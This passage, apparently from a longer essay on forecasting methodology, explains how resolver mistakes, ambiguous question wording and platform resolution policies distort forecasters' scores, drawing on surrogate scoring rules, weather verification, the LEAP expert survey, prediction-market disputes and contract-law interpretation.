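The 10% and 90% forecasters are equally good, but one now has a score three times as high as the other. Both have a logarithmic score of −0.325 when the outcomes are error-free, but the errors change it to −0.281 for the 10% forecaster and −0.721 for the 90% forecaster.

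Wrong outcomes can also change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions. On events with a true chance of 30%, someone who says 30% should beat someone who says 22% by 0.0064 on average. But if only 24% of the events are recorded as having happened, which is below the 26% midpoint between the two forecasts, the second forecaster wins by 0.0032.

A famous set of tornado forecasts shows how much a score can depend on missed events. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by an Australian weather research partnership, gives the results that the American forecaster Finley published in 1884. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and one was observed 28 of those times. Finley forecast no tornado 2,703 times, and one was observed 23 of those times. The forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of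 the time. When forecasts are all 0% or 100%, the Brier score is the share that were wrong, so Finley scored 0.034 and always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 0.018.

Now suppose that nobody reported half of the tornadoes, whatever Finley had forecast. The true count would be 102, with 56 following a tornado forecast and 46 following a forecast of none. Finley would have been wrong 90 times and the constant No 102 times, giving scores of 0.032 and 0.036. Finley comes out ahead if more than 44% of tornadoes went unreported. Nobody can say whether that many did, but the critic's comparison assumes that none did. (It is still a poor way to judge tornado forecasts, because it treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad.)

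A resolver who accepts a premature announcement as the event itself biases the record in the opposite direction, toward Yes. Even a small $b$ matters a lot when events are rare. If 2% of events happen and the resolver wrongly records Yes on 3% of the rest, the recorded rate is 4.9%, and forecasters who exaggerate the risk look better than those who get it right.

### Mistakes that follow the forecast

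The chance that a resolver records the wrong outcome can depend on the forecast as well as on what happened. A resolver who can see that the crowd gave an event 80% may read a doubtful report as confirming that it happened.

Suppose a crowd makes 80% forecasts and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the evidence is clear. If the evidence is unclear on 10% of questions and the resolver records whatever the crowd favoured on these, the crowd gets a squared error of 0.04 on each unclear question instead of 0.16 on average. Its mean Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.148, which makes it look better than it is. Only 2% of outcomes are wrong, because the crowd would have been right about 80% of the unclear cases. Reversing 2% of outcomes at random would instead have raised the score to 0.167, making the crowd look worse.

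This hurts the scores of people who disagree with the crowd. If the true chance is 70%, the crowd says 80% and a dissenter says 65%, the dissenter's expected Brier score should be better by 0.0075. But if 10% of questions are recorded as Yes regardless of what happened, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 73%, and the crowd's score is better by 0.0015.

A resolver who judges each person's predictions separately may also know who made them, and may give a respected forecaster the benefit of the doubt but not an unknown one. If both say 80%, both are calibrated and 10% of cases are unclear, ruling every unclear case for the first and against the second gives scores of 0.148 and 0.208, a gap of 0.060 that has nothing to do with skill.

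Adding more questions does not remove these errors. Luck averages out because a forecaster is lucky on some questions and unlucky on others, but a resolver who leans towards the crowd helps the crowd on every unclear question. In the 80% example, the resolver's lean shifts the score by 0.012. With 100 questions, the standard error of the mean score is about 0.023, so the lean would be hard to notice. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.0023, and the lean is five times as large. In a long record, the resolver's lean can therefore create a highly significant difference between two forecasters. Random mistakes don't cancel either, since they add $e(2p-1)^2$ however long the record is, but their effect is predictable from the forecast.

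Even careful checking can bias a score, because resolvers tend to recheck surprising outcomes. Suppose they record the wrong outcome on a random 5% of questions where the crowd correctly forecasts 95%, and then recheck every No. Half of those Nos are mistakes, because Yeses wrongly recorded as No are about as common as correctly recorded Nos. Fixing them lowers the expected Brier score from 0.088 to 0.045. That is slightly better than the true 0.0475, because mistakes in the forecaster's favour, where a true No was recorded as Yes, remain uncorrected. The bias is small here, and checking surprises is an efficient use of time, but a resolver who also rechecked a random sample of the Yeses could measure how much remained.

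### Correcting the score

If the two error rates are known, it is possible to calculate a score from the recorded outcomes that is right on average. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted the method from machine learning, where it allows systems to learn from data with wrong labels. Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the ordinary scores after a Yes and a No, under any strictly proper rule. The corrected scores are

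$$S^*(p,1) = \frac{(1-b)\,S(p,1) - a\,S(p,0)}{1-a-b} \qquad \text{when the record shows Yes}$$

$$S^*(p,0) = \frac{(1-a)\,S(p,0) - b\,S(p,1)}{1-a-b} \qquad \text{when the record shows No}$$

The proof takes two lines. If the event happened, the record shows Yes with probability $1-a$ and No with probability $a$. If it didn't, the probabilities are $b$ and $1-b$. The average corrected scores are therefore

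$$(1-a)\,S^*(p,1) + a\,S^*(p,0) = \frac{(1-a)(1-b) - ab}{1-a-b}\,S(p,1) = S(p,1)$$

$$b\,S^*(p,1) + (1-b)\,S^*(p,0) = \frac{(1-a)(1-b) - ab}{1-a-b}\,S(p,0) = S(p,0)$$

In both cases the other score cancels out, so the forecaster gets, on average, the score they would have received for the true outcome. This also restores the incentive to report an honest probability of the event.

Take the 95% forecast with 5% of outcomes reversed, so $a = b = 0.05$. The ordinary squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.9025. The corrected scores are

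$$S^*(p,1) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0025 - 0.05 \times 0.9025}{0.90} = -0.0475$$

$$S^*(p,0) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.9025 - 0.05 \times 0.0025}{0.90} = 0.9525$$

The record shows Yes 90.5% of the time, so the average is 0.905 × (−0.0475) + 0.095 × 0.9525 = 0.0475, the score that error-free outcomes would have given. The negative squared error on a recorded Yes compensates for the times when the resolver wrongly records a No, though it looks absurd on a single question.

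The price is more noise. The corrected scores for a Yes and a No are further apart than the ordinary ones by a factor of $1/(1-a-b)$, and Liu and colleagues show that the variance for a fixed forecast is

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{(1-a-b)^2}\,\big(S(p,1)-S(p,0)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is again the recorded rate of Yes. The table shows how many times more questions a calibrated forecaster needs for the corrected score to be as precise as an ordinary score on error-free outcomes.

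| Share of outcomes reversed | Forecasts of 80% | Forecasts of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 38.5 | 127 |

The method fails completely when $a+b=1$, because the recorded outcome is then independent of the truth. Liu and Chen (2018) prove this in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work. For example, a resolver who records No for 60% of events that happen and Yes for 40% of events that don't will record Yes 40% of the time either way.

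The correction also needs good estimates of $a$ and $b$, which a small audit will not provide. Bosse and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and could say only that the error rate was probably between 1.6% and 9.8%. If the true rate of reversals were 5%, the 95% forecaster's corrected score should be 0.0475, but using the lower figure would give 0.076 and using the higher one would give −0.001. In this example, checking more outcomes would help more than refining the formula.

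The same two error rates can also be used to correct a recorded frequency. Solving the earlier equation for $q$ gives $(r-b)/(1-a-b)$, which corrects the recorded 24% to 0.24/0.80 = 30%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems that grade answers, estimating the error rates from a separate set of items whose true labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

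When nobody knows the true outcomes, another way to estimate resolvers' error rates is to measure how often they disagree. If two resolvers each make independent random mistakes at a rate $e$, they disagree on a fraction $2e(1-e)$ of the questions. The experts who coded the Canadian intelligence forecasts disagreed on 10% of the 50 they both coded. If all of those disagreements were about Yes or No, each expert would have been wrong about 5% of the time. If every forecast were 10% or 90%, correcting the published Brier score of 0.074 for such mistakes would lower it to about 0.034. Random coding errors would therefore mean that the analysts were better than they seemed, whereas the dropped forecasts suggest that they were worse. But if both experts tended to resolve doubtful cases in the analysts' favor, they would have agreed with each other while making the same mistakes, and 0.074 would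 be too low.

Liu and Chen extend the idea considerably by treating another forecaster's report as a noisy outcome. With enough questions, they can estimate the report's error rates from how often pairs and groups of three forecasters agree. They need to know only whether more or fewer than half of the events happen. But the method assumes that forecasters' reports are independent given the true outcome, and forecasters who read the same news will often be wrong together.

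### What weather forecasters found

Weather services have long faced this problem because their observations come from instruments, spotters and pilots that make mistakes. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that ordinary proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations, which may be worse forecasts of the weather. These scores can also hide real changes in skill if the quality of observations changes over time. Suppose a forecaster's calibrated 95% forecasts stay equally good for a decade while the share of reversed outcomes falls from 10% to 5%. The Brier score improves from 0.129 to 0.088, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had improved. The same could happen on a platform that gets better at resolving questions.

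Ferro's error-corrected scores follow the same principle as those of Liu and colleagues, and Ferro tried them on forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, which observers often miss or misreport. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* also deals with these cases, using more reliable data or expert opinion to estimate the error rates. In *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Pocernich used research aircraft as the standard for judging ordinary pilots' reports of icing. Forecasting platforms could similarly have an expert re-resolve a sample of questions without seeing the forecasts.

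Measurement errors have a similar effect to reversed outcomes. In *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, Bessac and Naveau (2021) give an example in which the true values have a variance of 2 and the observations a variance of 3. A perfect forecast then looks too narrow, because its 90% intervals would contain only about 82% of the observations. Independent measurement error adds its variance to the average squared error, so the correction is to subtract that variance. Bessac and Naveau's wind speed data have an assumed observation error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average squared error of 1.25 against the instruments would be 1.00 against the actual wind.

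Unlike Ferro's method, theirs averages each observation's score over the true values that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. For the 95% forecast with 5% of outcomes reversed, a recorded No is equally likely to be a true No or a mistake, so it scores halfway between 0.0025 and 0.9025, or 0.4525. A recorded Yes is almost certainly correct and scores about 0.005. The average is again 0.0475, and individual scores vary much less than under Ferro's correction.

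That stability depends on knowing how likely the event was. In meteorology, long records of past weather can provide that probability. For a question about a coup or a merger, the obvious source is the forecast itself, but using it would be circular. If a forecaster says 95% when the true chance is 80%, treating 95% as correct gives an average score of 0.108, while the true outcomes would give 0.183. The method would treat about half of this forecaster's misses as probable recording errors. Ferro's approach needs only the error rates, so it is safer for such questions.

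The largest recent comparison shows how much the choice of observations can matter. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, evaluated forecasts of record-breaking heat over land in 2022 against two standard datasets. These were ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES-fc0, the starting conditions for the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. That is 51% of the ERA5 cases, compared with 65% for less extreme heat, above the 90th percentile.

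These disagreements changed the ranking. Two AI models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at every threshold when scored against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based system had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two AI models had been tuned on HRES-fc0 and gave high probabilities to records that appeared only there, which counted as hits against HRES-fc0 and false alarms against ERA5. An older AI model trained on ERA5 came last against HRES-fc0 but clearly beat the physics-based system against ERA5. A forecasting system trained on one platform's past resolutions could gain the same kind of advantage by learning how that platform tends to resolve questions.

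Wessel and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had been directly trained on. The AI models still scored better, and the better of the two improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and 19% at three and a half. Second, they applied Ferro's correction, treating each dataset in turn as a noisy version of the other. Because the disagreements between the datasets depended on the forecast, they estimated separate error rates for ten bands of forecast probability. After this correction, the AI models scored better whichever dataset served as the truth.

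The banded correction is right on average, but the score is no longer proper, because a forecaster near the edge of a band could move into the next one to get more favourable error rates. The correction also becomes unreliable for the most extreme heat. When $1-a-b$ falls below 0.05, it multiplies the gap between a hit and a miss by more than 20, and Wessel and colleagues treat the corrected score as only diagnostic. The station readings are stronger evidence because they don't depend on estimated error rates, although both datasets used those readings as inputs.

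## Forecasting the resolver instead of the event

A score compares each forecast with the recorded outcome, so the forecast that scores best on average is the probability that the resolver will record Yes. On most questions this is almost the same as the probability of the event, but the two can be far apart if the wording is loose or the resolver makes mistakes. Skilled forecasters will then submit probabilities that differ from their beliefs about the event.

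### The probability of a ruling

A resolver may record Yes when the event happened or when it didn't, so the chance of a Yes is

$$P(\text{ruled Yes}) = P(\text{event})\,P(\text{ruled Yes}\mid\text{event}) + P(\text{no event})\,P(\text{ruled Yes}\mid\text{no event})$$

This is the earlier equation for the recorded rate, $r = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q)$, but $q$ is now one forecaster's belief about the event, and $a$ and $b$ are that forecaster's beliefs about the resolver's mistakes. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is $r$. Reporting $q$ instead adds $(q-r)^2$ to the expected Brier score.

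Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 23% chance, and expects a panel to rule Yes 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a Yes is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361$$

so the forecaster should say 36% while believing 23%. Sticking to 23% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.017. With this panel, nobody should say less than 20% or more than 90%, however sure they are about the event. Beliefs below 67% move up and beliefs above 67% move down.

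A reader who sees only the forecast cannot work back to the belief. Each of these forecasters should say 36%:

| Belief that the event will happen | Chance of a Yes if it happens | Chance of a Yes if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 33% |
| 23% | 90% | 20% |
| 36% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 15% |

Something similar happened with a public set of Covid forecasts run by the company Good Judgment. The questions asked how many cases and deaths Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021. The wording seemed clear until it emerged that limited testing had left a large gap between reported and estimated totals. Forecasters then spent part of their effort guessing which figure would count.

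### The LEAP survey

The figures of 23%, 90% and 20% come from a published criticism of a real survey. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For one question, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The experts then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur.

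Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure of it.

The best answer depends on exactly what the question asks and how the organisers score it. For the forecaster above, treating the 90% and 20% as either chances or shares of the panel:

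| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by squared error) | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by absolute error) | 20% |

The last two differ because squared error rewards forecasting the average of the possible shares, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median. If there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%, the median is 20%. The panelists answered the question about shares, but a footnote in the report described the question about the most common choice, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first question.

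Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Since the volcanologists will almost all agree, a forecaster who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and one who gives it 49% should answer 0%. Those answers are correct under absolute error, but LEAP used squared error, under which the best answers are 51% and 49%. If the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, the expected share therefore equals the probability of the event. With a less reliable panel, the expected share is still a probability, but of a randomly chosen panelist picking the scenario rather than of the scenario happening.

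This works only if respondents do the arithmetic, and some probably didn't. One of the forecasters had described the 23% as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice. They admitted the mistake in the comments under the post and called it decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

Murphy defended the presentation as an appeal to "intersubjective resolution", which means treating the judgment of an informed group as the outcome when there is no objective one. Forecasters can then be rewarded for accuracy on questions such as how fast AI has progressed. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments. Another LEAP researcher, Ezra Karger, pointed out that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give useful information by forecasting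 everybody else's choice. Karger also said that the criticism did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. Critics accepted that they were objecting to one question out of 18, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Murphy had earlier agreed to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three.

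The original error can be bounded. If respondents answered the simpler question by mistake, 23% was the right figure. If they forecast the panel correctly and expected it to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, an answer of 23% implies a belief of (0.23 − 0.10)/0.80, or 16%. If they expected the 90% and 20% rates from the example, it implies 4%. Nobody asked respondents how reliable they thought the panel would be, so their answers don't show which estimate is closest.

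The obvious remedy is to ask forecasters for their own probability of the scenario, their forecast of the panel's ruling, and the share of panelists they expect to agree if the scenario happens. Only the first cannot be scored, but the extra questions make a long survey longer. In a 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert said 80%, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question clearly asks about the panel's ruling, but the heading above the result leaves the panel out and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

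### Letter or intent

Forecasters can predict a resolver more easily if they know what the resolver will rely on. Metaculus relies on the written criteria, which override the background section on a question's page if the two conflict.

Reading resolution criteria literally can produce odd results. A Metaculus question for the 20/20 Insight Prediction Contest asked whether Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate. The seats split evenly, and the vice president's casting vote gave Democrats control, which many people would call a majority. But the question resolved No because the criteria required 51 seats. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, asked whether student debt would be forgiven, under rules that required a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and traders who had correctly predicted it lost money.

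The best argument for resolving a question by its literal text is that the text is the only thing all forecasters share. They can study it before they forecast, while the question writer's purpose may be known only to the writer and a few friends. A resolver who sticks to the text is also easier to predict, so forecasters can spend their effort on the event.

A forecaster who follows a question's text may end up forecasting a different event from the one people wanted to know about. A question in the Good Judgment tournament asked about a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. It was meant to measure the risk of military conflict, but its criteria required only a fatal incident, and it was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, thought this showed how hard life is to predict.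 David Manheim, who has written about methods of resolving forecasts, blamed the mismatch between the question and its purpose.

Manheim wants a question's purpose to count for more, but only to decide between interpretations when the wording is unclear. Under this rule the Senate question would still resolve No. Manheim also wants questions to be closer to what their writers care about. A question on whether Democrats will pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 Senate votes is precise, but it resolves No if Congress folds the bill into another one. A question on whether Congress will enact a bill *such as* H.R. 2280, limiting purchases of guns on someone else's behalf, is closer to what the writer cares about. Manheim conceded that it would be worse under Metaculus' current system because it is harder to resolve.

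A commenter replied that people disagree about what is clear, and that flexible rulings work only in small groups of like-minded people. This is the main weakness of relying on intent. Two forecasters who agree about the world can get different scores because one knows the resolver better.

The two approaches differ most when a question's wording is unclear. Metaculus may annul the question, while Manheim would resolve it according to its purpose. Following the purpose is better if the writer stated it when the question opened, because forecasters could then take it into account. If the writer explains the purpose only after the event, the resolver has too much freedom.

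Longer criteria don't remove the problem, since each added condition is another way for the ruling to depart from the headline question, as in the student debt case. One proposal was to publish several versions of a question with slightly different wording and resolve each one literally, so that differences between the forecasts would show how much depended on the wording. Manheim thought this too expensive, because having a couple of dozen people each spend half an hour updating a forecast already takes thousands of dollars' worth of time per question every week.

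### What the remedies do to scores

The earlier example, with a 30% chance of a clear Yes, a 50% chance of a clear No and a 20% chance of an unclear outcome, shows how much depends on the platform's policy. The right-hand column gives the expected Brier score for scored questions.

| What the platform does if the outcome is unclear | Best forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always rules No | 30% | 0.210 |
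| Annuls the question | 37.5% | 0.234 |
| Rules Yes half the time | 40% | 0.240 |
| Records one half | 40% | 0.190 |
| Always rules Yes | 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster has the same information in every row. Comparing Brier scores across platforms with different policies therefore confuses forecasting skill with the effects of those policies, even if every forecaster knows the local rules.

Metaculus prefers to clarify an open question early, but may also do so when the criteria contradict each other or when it can add detail without changing the meaning much. The timing affects scores because a forecast counts for as long as it stands. Suppose a forecaster says 70% under a broad reading, moves to 20% when administrators announce a narrow one, and the question resolves No. If the Brier score is averaged over 100 days, a clarification on day 20 gives a score of 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.130,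 and one on day 80 gives 0.400. Someone who guessed the narrow reading and forecast 20% from the start would score 0.040.

Forecasters who spot an ambiguity may also have a reason to keep quiet. A commenter on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explained that when a trader on Manifold asks for a clarification, the answer is public, and somebody else may trade on it first. Metaculus discourages this silence by holding late complaints to a higher standard of evidence.

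When a source disappears, Metaculus distinguishes between questions about what that source will publish and questions that use it only to approximate the truth. The second kind can be resolved with a different source. LEAP provides for a replacement in some of its questions, which might otherwise be lost. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a market on one of them, relies on a future edition of a study by the St. Louis Federal Reserve or "a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel". A forecaster who expects the original study to report 18% and a replacement to report 30%, with a 25% chance of a replacement, should give an average of 21%, a figure that neither study is likely to publish.

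Metaculus's Resolution Councils reduce the number of annulled questions, so fewer hard cases vanish from the record. But forecasters must then predict how the panel's members will rule, and Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. Using several members helps if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the members share. The 20/20 Insight contest promised to consult at least three independent people on contested cases, without telling them who the participants were or what the organisers hoped to find. Withholding the participants' identities is good protection against resolvers who favour respected forecasters.

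Metaculus re-resolves questions to correct mistakes, but it also plans for re-resolution on some questions. An election question may resolve on the first results, so that forecasters get quick feedback, and re-resolve if the final count differs. The best forecast is then the probability that the final ruling is Yes, and a score can change long after the question closed. The Brier score of a 90% forecast falls from 0.81 to 0.01 when a No becomes a Yes.

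**Resolving to a probability.** Manifold allows a market to settle at a value such as 75%, so that each Yes share pays 75% of its full value. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for events that partly happened. The best forecast is the probability-weighted average of the values at which the question might settle. As the table shows, the expected score is flattering, because no forecast can be very far from a middling value.

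Somebody still has to choose the number. For a baseball game cut short by rain, Manheim suggested using the share of past games that teams in the same position won. A commenter preferred the last market price, which includes all the information traders have. The market price would be a poor choice for a track record, because the crowd would get a perfect score on every question it helped to settle.

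On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it. This makes questions quick to write, and Manifold's staff have defended it as a way to get markets on far more topics. But the price can depend heavily on the creator's opinions. A critic of a market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022 argued that a serious trader deciding whether the probability was 5% or 10% would investigate the creator's sympathies in the war.

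In another Manifold market, traders bet on how much of Petrov Day would pass before someone used a special button to take down the homepage of LessWrong, a discussion site. The page went down within a few hours because a bug let unauthorised users press the button. Traders who bet on an early time were right about when the page would go down, but the market's creator decided that this didn't count, let the market continue, and later voided it.

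Voiding a market (N/A) also takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and sold. It encourages traders to exploit ambiguities, too. A trader can notice one, buy Yes at 20 cents without asking about it, and demand a refund if the creator rules No. If the chance of a Yes ruling is 20%, the bet's expected profit is zero without the refund and 0.2 × 80 = 16 cents if the trader always gets it. The post therefore treats a trader's request for N/A as a reason to refuse it. Creators can avoid most of these problems by announcing in advance what would void the market, as long as the condition is unrelated to the answer.

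### Can traders price in ambiguity?

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) uses Venezuela's 2024 presidential election to argue that unclear questions are a serious problem. Polymarket's criteria relied primarily on official information from Venezuela but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. On Polymarket, where holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes, Maduro's price fell from 84% to 57% over several days, and the market resolved to González. Metaculus resolved a fairly similarly worded question to Maduro. Manifold's question specified whoever the electoral council declared the winner, which also meant Maduro. A forecaster who correctly predicted both the vote and the government's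 response could be scored as right on one site and wrong on another.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that perhaps 5% of markets end in dispute and that traders can allow for it. The commenter argued that someone with positions in 10,000 markets might find 500 unclear, but would win about as many of those as they lost. Another put the share on Polymarket at only 0.3% to 1%, based on three to ten cases a year among more than a thousand markets. A third guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold were ambiguous enough to change their forecast by more than ten points. These are impressions rather than counts, and they measure different things, since a question can be ambiguous without ending in a dispute.

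The ruling formula shows when the reply works. If 5% of questions are unclear and the resolver decides those as if by coin toss, the best forecast is $0.95q + 0.025$. A belief of 50% stays at 50% and a belief of 70% becomes 69%, which hardly matters. But a belief of 1% becomes 3.5%, so anyone who reads the price of an unlikely event as its probability will overestimate the risk more than threefold. If only 0.5% of questions are unclear, a belief of 1% becomes 1.2%.

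The calculation also assumes that every question is equally likely to be unclear. The post argues that controversial questions are much more likely to be, and those are the ones for which a trustworthy forecast would be most useful. If 5% of all questions are unclear, they could be half the questions in a contested tenth of the market. Losses from unclear rulings cancel out only if the rulings don't consistently favor one side, which is a poor assumption where a resolver tends to side with the crowd or with official sources.

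Arbitrage normally keeps prices on different sites in line, but it works less well when the sites might rule differently. Suppose Yes costs 70 cents on one site and 80 cents on another. Buying Yes on the first and No on the second costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if both sites rule the same way, for a profit of 10 cents. If there is a 5% chance that the first site rules No and the second Yes, the trader could lose all 90 cents, and the average profit drops to 5 cents. The price gap may even exist because the second site's rules make a Yes more likely, in which case there is no mistake to correct.

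Nobody in the exchange offered data on whether ambiguity had made markets less accurate or less popular. The reply is convincing as advice to traders, who can demand a better price for taking the risk. It doesn't help people who use the price to learn about the event, because they can't tell how much of the price reflects expectations about the resolver. Augur, another prediction market, let traders bet on a market being declared invalid. If Yes trades at 30 cents, No at 50 and Invalid at 20, a reader can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the question itself.

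## How courts and contract bodies read ambiguous terms

Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a contract, and courts have long had to decide what a contract means after both sides know which reading favors them. American courts generally start with the words, then ask whether they have more than one reasonable meaning, look at outside evidence if so, and as a last resort choose the reading less favorable to whoever wrote the text. Each step would affect a forecaster's score differently.

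A court can rarely annul a dispute the way Metaculus annuls an ambiguous question. If an insurer and a policyholder disagree about a word, one of them has to bear the loss. One exception, and the closest legal parallel to an annulled question, is the English case of Raffles v Wichelhaus (1864), in which a buyer had agreed to take cotton from a ship called the *Peerless*, sailing from Bombay. Two ships fit that description, one sailing in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller the December one, and the buyer refused the cotton when the later ship arrived. The court found for the buyer. Lawyers usually take the case to mean that there was no contract to enforce, because the two sides had never agreed on a ship.

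### From the words to the writer

If a contract's words have only one reasonable meaning, courts normally apply it, whatever one side says it had in mind. Benoliel (2017), in *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts*, calls this the textualist theory. Under contextualism, the judge can consider the surrounding circumstances from the start. Most US states follow textualism, while California and the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has enacted, follow contextualism. Companies seem to prefer textualism. Benoliel examined 1,521 commercial contracts that firms had disclosed to the US securities regulator and found that 75.28% had a merger clause, which declares the document to be the whole agreement and typically leads courts to apply textualist rules.

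The effect of plain meaning on a track record depends on how the question writer wrote the criteria. If several conditions must all hold, near misses resolve No, which helps people who give low probabilities, as happened in the student debt market. Broad criteria turn marginal events into Yes, as when one stabbing counted as a violent confrontation in the South China Sea. Careful readers can allow for either, so plain meaning mainly hurts the scores of people who forecast the headline instead of the criteria.

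The second step is to decide whether the text is ambiguous. Garner gives the stock test in *Ambiguity in Law*, which is whether a provision has more than one reasonable interpretation. Disagreement between the parties is not enough. Garner adds that judges talk about ambiguity constantly but are remarkably reluctant to find it when deciding a case.

On a platform that annuls unclear questions, the strictness of this test largely determines how many are annulled. Suppose someone gives 90% on every question and is right on 90% of the clear ones but only 70% of the doubtful ones, which make up a tenth of the record. The true Brier score is 0.106. It improves to 0.090 if a lax test removes all the doubtful questions, and worsens to 0.116 if the test is so strict that graders rule on them all and choose the wrong reading 30% of the time.

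Once a court has found an ambiguity, it looks for outside evidence of what the parties meant, such as drafts, negotiations and trade customs. Evidence from before the dispute counts for much more than anything the parties say afterwards. Likewise, a question writer's comment from the week the question opened can settle a doubt about a forecast, but a forecaster who later explains what they meant already knows the outcome. A grader who accepts such explanations will resolve most doubtful cases in the forecaster's favour.

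When a contract omits a term, courts fill the gap with the customary one. Metaculus has similar defaults. A deadline with no time zone is in Coordinated Universal Time, and a question that asks when something will happen but specifies only a month resolves to the middle of that month. Defaults set before anyone has forecast can't be chosen to favour one forecaster's guess.

The last rule is *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American law, courts generally prefer the reasonable meaning that works against the party who supplied the words, because that party could have written more clearly. The rule matters most in insurance, where the company writes the policy and the customer signs it. In Vargas v. Insurance Company of North America (1981), a plane flying from New York to Puerto Rico crashed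 in international waters. The policy covered accidents "within" the United States, its territories, Canada or Mexico. The trial court found the crash was not covered, but the appeals court reversed because the insurer had to show that its reading was the only fair one and had not done so.

A grader can apply the same rule to columnists, analysts and anyone else who words their own predictions. Take a forecaster who says 80% every time and is right on 80% of the clear predictions, for a Brier score of 0.16. If the grader counts every unclear prediction as a miss, the score becomes

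$$0.16 + 0.48\,u$$

where $u$ is the share that were unclear. With 30% unclear, the score is 0.304. Once more than about 19% are unclear, the forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50%. This is the upper limit from the missing-data bounds, so it is the least favourable estimate of accuracy and not the most likely one. Its merit is as an incentive, because a forecaster can avoid the whole penalty by writing clearly. A grader who wants to measure skill should give the lower limit beside it.

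The rule is much less useful on platforms that don't score question writers. Metaculus staff write many of its questions, and moderators edit the ones that users propose. Ruling against the writer would penalize the forecasters who shared the writer's reading. The clearest case of a forecaster writing and resolving a question alone is a private question on Metaculus, which doesn't count toward the overall score.

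### One occurrence or two

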